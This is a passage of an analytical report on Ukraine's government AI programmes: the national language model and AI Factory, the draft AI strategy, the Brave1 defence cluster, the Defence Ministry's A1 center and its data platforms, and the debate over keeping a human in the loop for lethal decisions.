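These results support Kyslyi's case for open models but weaken the case for Siaivo. The Gemma among the leaders is Google's standard release, with no Ukrainian adaptation. MamayLM is also a Gemma model, adapted by INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria. INSAIT has since released a second generation, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and a free public chat. The previous version was downloaded more than 54,000 times. Ukraine could host any of these models today and connect it to its own sources, which is all that Kyslyi's argument requires.

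Siaivo could still add a large, legally cleared collection of Ukrainian texts, a more efficient tokeniser and a team that knows how to train the next model. The texts may well outlast the model, since developers can use them with later open models. To justify the model itself, the partners would need to show that it beats both MamayLM and an unmodified Gemma 4 on the Center's own leaderboard.

### AI Factory and the shortage of computing power

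The plan is to move the finished Siaivo from cloud services to AI Factory, which will consist of clusters of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) with cooling and data storage. Волошин reported in June 2026 that the state had bought part of the equipment and might later expand to dozens of clusters. Kyslyi describes AI Factory as a joint initiative with NVIDIA and expects businesses to benefit as well as the state.

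The computing infrastructure is also late. The OECD's entry, *AI Centre of Excellence under the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, lists the global supply of components as the Center's main difficulty, with rising demand delaying deliveries. The OECD last updated the entry on 26 November 2026, though parts of it may be older, and it says only that the Center has begun to develop the national infrastructure. When dev.ua credited Ovcharenko with launching AI Factory, it must have meant starting the project, because the launch was still on Kyslyi's list of tasks two months later.

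Mintsyfra is preparing models for the courts with Beyond.pl, a Polish company whose data centres are in Poland. Any model run there would be subject to EU law and out of range of most Russian strikes, but it would not meet Kyslyi's condition that data stay in Ukraine.

Other plans for domestic computing have appeared alongside AI Factory. In June 2026 Kyivstar signed a memorandum on domestic AI capacity with a different ministry, the Economy Ministry. Komarov said the first phase could need at least 3 to 5 megawatts and tens of millions of dollars, with financial backing from Kyivstar's parent company, VEON. He described current Ukrainian demand as limited but strategically important, and saw a market among local firms that were too small to interest global cloud companies. At the same event an NVIDIA manager, Patrycja Sokalska-Pomacho, said Ukraine lacked the infrastructure to keep the value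 of its operational, cultural and language data in the country.

In October, Ferchuk announced a tender for private investors to build a large sovereign data centre in Ukraine. NV presented the centre as an expansion of AI Factory. Researchers and state engineers would use it to experiment with the most advanced models and specialised ones for sensitive state and defence data. The ministry has not explained how the tender fits with the Kyivstar plan, and the two could compete for the same customers and equipment.

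### A strategy still in draft

The government's first AI policy was a concept for the development of AI, which the Cabinet approved in December 2020. It included defence among its priority fields. After a sector analysis in April 2025, Mintsyfra drafted a strategy to 2030 and presented it at that year's WINWIN Summit. Tsvok led work on the strategy while he ran the Center, so the Center had a large part in a document that names it as a coordinator.

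The definition of sovereignty is the most important part of the draft for defence, because its reference to security needs gives the military a claim on both Siaivo and AI Factory. But the draft sets aside no new money for either, which helps explain why a phone company is paying for the model and why Ferchuk is looking for investors to build a data centre.

There is no sign that the Cabinet had adopted the strategy by early December 2026. At the end of October, Sholomko was still discussing what it should contain. The draft's first governance phase starts in 2026, so most of that year has apparently passed without an approved plan.

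The AI law is being developed separately. A working group first met in June 2026, and the ministry wanted the law passed by the end of the year. The group can draw on some experience from a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI products under expert supervision. Літвінова reported that the sandbox received 90 applications in a year and that 15 products had completed the checks.

### From 41st place to the top three

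Ukraine rose 13 places in the Oxford Insights index, from 54th to 41st, although some ministry pages give the rise as 14. To meet Fedorov's target of reaching the index's top three by 2030, it would have to climb another 38 places, or between seven and eight a year.

The latest rise was faster than that, but the pace will be hard to keep up. The 2024 edition of the index measured government readiness under three headings: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Ukraine can improve the first with strategies, laws and services such as Diia.AI. The other two depend more on capital and computing power. Ukraine is short of both, and the leading countries are investing heavily in them.

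The index is also an imperfect test of Fedorov's target because it measures readiness rather than use. A government can score well for its plans and data even if its officials rarely use AI tools. Ukraine might do better in a ranking of AI services that citizens use, but Mintsyfra would need to choose such a measure before 2030 for anyone to tell whether it had met the target.

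## The defence mandate, Brave1 and the Defence Ministry's A1 center

Defence was one of the Center's two main fields from the start, but almost nothing about that work is public. Most of the publicly visible work on Ukrainian military AI belongs to the Brave1 cluster, which pays developers, and the Ministry of Defence, which holds the battlefield data and has had its own AI center since March 2026.

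### What is public about the Center's defence work

Mintsyfra kept the Center's defence goals secret from the start. The launch notice, which UNN's *AI for the state, business and education* reproduced, listed them only as "non-public goals". Borniakov, then a deputy minister, included automatic identification of battlefield targets among examples of what AI can do in several fields. His remark does not show that the Center was building such a system.

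Neither official list of the Center's work includes a defence product. The OECD's entry, *AI Centre of Excellence under the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, names five solutions: Diia.AI, an HR platform, a tool for EU integration, a tool for examining documents and a platform for sharing ideas. All five are civilian, as are the ten tools on the Center's own site. The entry describes specific defence applications as confidential and adds that the Center "is expected to contribute" to AI in the security sector. This wording is cautious for a unit that had held a defence mandate since early 2025, but the passage may be older than the entry's last update in November 2026.

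In *Defense AI Center “A1”*, the notice that introduced A1's leaders, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine credited Tsvok with work on defence AI solutions alongside his civilian projects. Fedorov added that Tsvok and Ovcharenko had "worked on defense AI projects" together. Neither statement names a project, and since both men also held posts in Mintsyfra, the projects may not have been the Center's. Secrecy about weapons is normal in wartime and doesn't imply that little happened, but it means nobody outside government can check whether the Center met its defence goals.

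### Brave1 pays for other people's inventions

Mintsyfra's visible defence work goes mainly through Brave1, which the government founded in 2023. Borniakov chairs its supervisory board, and Mintsyfra counts Brave1's grants among its own results. The Ministry of Defence also runs joint projects with Brave1.

A developer with a promising product can apply to Brave1 for a grant to develop it further. The cluster also handles codification, the official registration a product needs before the armed forces can take it into regular supply. Combat trials come under a separate framework called Test in Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*.

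This approach predates the Center. The Washington think tank CSIS found in its November 2024 report, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, that officials considered private companies faster and better at developing technology than the state. The government therefore concentrated on grants for young companies, prototype tests and simpler rules for adopting new products. CSIS also found that Ukraine had no long-term strategy for military AI, so the effort focused on immediate tactical needs.

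In November 2026, Ferchuk reported that Brave1 had financed 116 grants worth more than 963 million hryvnias in 100 days, an average of about 8.3 million each. Some of the money went to radars and air-to-air missiles. In the same period, Brave1 opened a portal that introduces Ukrainian engineers to vetted foreign investors, and Ukraine and NATO started a €10 million contest for counter-drone projects. Ferchuk did not say how many of the 116 grants involved AI, so the total does not measure spending on military AI.

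The Center's job is different in principle, because its staff build products themselves, with companies as partners. But the two could overlap. The Center must also support startups, so a startup with an AI product for the army might reasonably approach either one. No published document appears to divide the work between them.

### How A1 arose

Parliament appointed Fedorov minister of defence in January 2026 with 277 votes, according to UNN's *Fedorov becomes new Minister of Defense* (2026). Two months later the ministry had its own AI center. On 17 March Britain announced that it would give the new unit £500,000 and use the lessons for its own defence, according to the UK government's *Ukraine Defence Partnership set to boost global production and national security* (2026). The announcement gave no period for the funding, which would pay for a small team of specialists but not much computing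 infrastructure.

Fedorov brought WINWIN's organisational model to the Defence Ministry. WINWIN had promised a center of excellence for each field of civilian innovation, and he now promised one for each key area of warfare, including drones, artillery and long-range strikes. A1 was the first, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches first AI center of excellence*. He brought over the WINWIN AI Center's two most senior people, Tsvok and Ovcharenko, to lead it.

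A1's main task is to develop tools for the battlefield. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Artificial intelligence in warfare* describes systems that analyse combat data, predict what Russian forces will do and model possible responses, as well as planned AI for drones and ground robots that must work without GPS and under electronic jamming. Away from the front, A1 is supposed to produce AI agents for procurement, financial audits and recruitment, and simulated environments in which arms makers can design and test weapons.

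Tsvok gave a fuller account in a June interview with LB.ua, *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026). By then A1 had its own developers and a research division, and military units were testing its products. He did not see A1 as a competitor to private companies. It can help improve products that already work and build ones that don't yet exist. He also wanted a "bureaucracy killer" to spare officers routine reports. But he still thought it was too early to disclose the exact projects.

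He acknowledged that success was hard to measure. His stated objective was "to eliminate 50,000 Russian personnel per month", with AI judged by how far it speeds up strikes, makes them more accurate and reduces Ukrainian losses. A1 was still working out with the units how to measure this. A month's Russian losses also depend on the number of drones, the weather and how often Russian troops attack, so the total could rise for reasons unrelated to AI or stay the same even if AI helped.

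### SPECTR and the change of minister

By September 2026 A1 had a planning platform called SPECTR, which analyses battlefield data, looks for patterns, recommends options to commanders and takes over some headquarters paperwork. Several combat units were testing it, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*. SPECTR can connect to software the forces already use and can run locally on devices built for sensitive data. Tsvok described the work as an operating system for waging war. UNITED24 Media gave no test results, so it is not yet possible to say whether SPECTR predicts Russian movements better than experienced staff officers do.

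By then, A1's political sponsor, Fedorov, had lost his post in the July reshuffle. *Zelensky vs Fedorov*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, reported that the president blamed this on Fedorov's conflict with the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi. Slow reform of mobilisation also served as a pretext. Fedorov replied that Syrskyi and the General Staff had sabotaged the reform. The dispute did not directly concern A1.

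Yevhenii Khmara, a former senior officer of the Security Service of Ukraine, became acting minister on 16 July, according to Kyiv Independent's *Parliament votes through Yevhen Khmara to succeed Fedorov as defense minister* (2026). Parliament confirmed him on 19 August with 312 votes. According to ArmyInform's *Yevhenii Khmara Appointed Minister of Defence of Ukraine* (2026), he first had to leave military service because only a civilian may hold the post.

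A1 continued after the dismissal of Fedorov, who had created it. Tsvok was still its head on 25 September, more than two months later, and in November Khmara was signing agreements on defence AI himself.

### Who controls the battlefield data

A model that recognises tanks from the air must be trained on pictures of tanks, preferably taken by the same kind of drone and showing the same weather and camouflage as in combat. Ukraine has more such material than any company could collect. It gives developers access through two platforms, neither of which the Center runs.

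The first was Brave1 Dataroom, which opened in January 2026 and runs on software from the American company Palantir. Brave1 implements it with the Ministry of Defence, the armed forces and a military-intelligence research institute, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* also lists Mintsyfra as a partner. The Dataroom started with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Ukrainian developers can train and test models there once they pass a security check. By June more than 100 companies were doing so, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

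Avengers Labs belongs to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies built it and also develops DELTA, the army's system for sharing a live picture of the battlefield. The platform holds 5 million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA, showing infantry, tanks, artillery, air defences and drones. A Cabinet resolution of March 2026 sets the terms. Companies must have no owners, managers or business in Russia and must not be under sanctions, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

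Foreign governments began joining within weeks of the first Ukrainian companies. Britain became the first partner on 24 August, when Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an agreement in Kyiv. One of the first pilot projects uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard military bases, and another explores low-power AI chips for drones, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that Ukraine agreed in September to let up to twelve British defence firms train models on the platform. Denmark joined on 18 November.

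Partners bring their models to the platform, train them inside its protected environment and leave with the improved models, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). They do not receive the pictures, so Ukraine keeps bargaining power because partners have to come back to train their next model. This arrangement is also a stricter form of data sovereignty than Mintsyfra has achieved with Diia.AI, which still sends citizens' requests to a Google model.

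| Body or platform | Who runs it | Role in military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brave1 | Government cluster, whose results Mintsyfra reports | Funds developers and connects them with the military |
| Brave1 Dataroom | Brave1, with the Ministry of Defence and other partners | Lets Ukrainian companies train models on aerial targets |
| Avengers Labs | Ministry of Defence (the DELTA team) | Lets Ukrainian and partner-country developers train models on 5 million frames |
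| A1 | Ministry of Defence | Builds and tests its own tools, including SPECTR |
| The Center | Mintsyfra | Has a defence goal, but no publicly named product |

### Did the Center's mandate move to A1?

No public decision transferred the Center's defence work. The case that it moved anyway rests on staff moves and on the Ministry of Defence's access to data and combat units. The minister who gave the Center its mandate went to that ministry, and both of the Center's leaders followed. A1 took on the tasks one would expect of a defence AI unit, in a ministry that already had the data and direct contact with combat units. When LB.ua asked Tsvok about data for manufacturers, he named Brave1, the Dataroom, Avengers and the DELTA team. The published interview does not mention the Center, which he had run until that spring.

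Kyslyi, the WINWIN center's new head, has not claimed a defence role for it either. The priorities he gave Shevchenko are civilian. Ferchuk's column puts defence technology first among Mintsyfra's next priorities, together with resilient communications, but the defence results she lists are those of Brave1 and of companies in the ministry's special tax regime for technology firms.

The other reading is that the Center still supports the military by supplying models and computing power. Its website still lists the defence goal, and Ferchuk's planned data centre is partly for defence data. A military headquarters might well prefer a Ukrainian-language model on a state server to a foreign chatbot for summarising its reports.

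This role is still in the future, since the national language model and AI Factory are both unfinished and neither ministry has announced that A1 will use them. A1 is also developing its own AI infrastructure. The first reading, that the active part of the mandate went to the Ministry of Defence with the people who held it, is therefore the stronger one for 2026. It is unknown whether unfinished projects went too, because Mintsyfra never published what they were.

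### The dispute over human in the loop

Ukraine's stated rule for combat decisions is "human in the loop", meaning that an AI system may propose a strike but a person approves it. The reason for the rule was at first more practical than the usual ethical argument that machines should not decide whom to kill. GZERO Media's March 2025 interview *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reported that recognition software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, but the mistake persuaded the people involved that they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

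Tsvok defends the rule but doubts that it can last in its present form. In an April 2026 interview with the Associated Press, he said the aim was battlefield efficiency rather than fully autonomous "killer robots" (Gatopoulos and Arhirova, *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*). In June he told Reuters that AI systems could eventually outpace people, who would then slow decisions down. "How do we keep up with making decisions that autonomous systems propose?" he asked, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's version, *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026).

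He worries about competition with Russia. He expects a "war of operating systems" within three to five years if the fighting continues, and thinks the side that has more data and understands it better will gain the advantage. A senior Ukrainian air-defence commander had already told Reuters that Russia was increasingly using AI to plan its missile and drone attacks (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). A side that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose an exchange of fire with one that does not.

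The objection is that speed does not improve a system's judgement, and that faster strikes leave less time to notice a mistake. The ministry reports that the detection system trained on Avengers data finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, but it gives no rate of false alarms. That rate matters more to this dispute, because a tank the software misses is a lost opportunity, whereas a friendly soldier or civilian it marks as an enemy could die if nobody checks.

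There is little formal criticism of A1's plans. The OECD's *Ukraine Warns of AI-Driven Paradigm Shift in Warfare* (2026), an entry in its AI incidents monitor, classed the plans Tsvok described to Reuters as an AI hazard, meaning they could plausibly lead to harm such as accelerated lethal action. A machine wrote the assessment from a news report, and it is not an OECD position. It identified no harm that had already happened.

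Tsvok proposes to deal with mistakes by matching autonomy to risk. In the LB.ua interview he described a gun turret facing a direction from which only the enemy can come. If the commanders are certain that none of their own forces are in the area, he thinks the turret can operate by itself. If civilians may be there, somebody has to manage that risk, and he still generally prefers that a person make the final decision. The weak point is the commanders' certainty, because soldiers get lost, retreat by unexpected routes or try to surrender, and a turret that recognises objects may not recognise these situations.

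Incoming drones are an easier case because destroying a Shahed kills no one on board. Hubina (2026) reported in *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data* that Mintsyfra said openly that the Dataroom would speed up systems that detect and intercept Russian assets "without human intervention". Interception still endangers friendly aircraft and people under the debris, but few would insist on a separate human decision for each drone in a mass attack on a city.

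Human control is a harder question at Avengers Labs, since its dataset includes infantry. The Ministry of Defence describes two common uses for models trained there. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, so a person has clearly made the decision. In the other, the machine enters an assigned area, finds a target on its own and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". Tsvok likewise describes algorithms that carry out tasks within limits set by a human operator. Whether this still counts as having a human in the loop depends on what the person approves. Someone who approves a mission in advance has chosen the area and the kind of target, but has not seen the particular person or vehicle the drone will hit.

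The ministry has not said publicly which of these meanings its rule has, and the law may not settle the question. CSIS reported in 2024 that Mintsyfra did not plan to regulate AI in defence. The AI law that Mintsyfra is now drafting follows EU rules, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.
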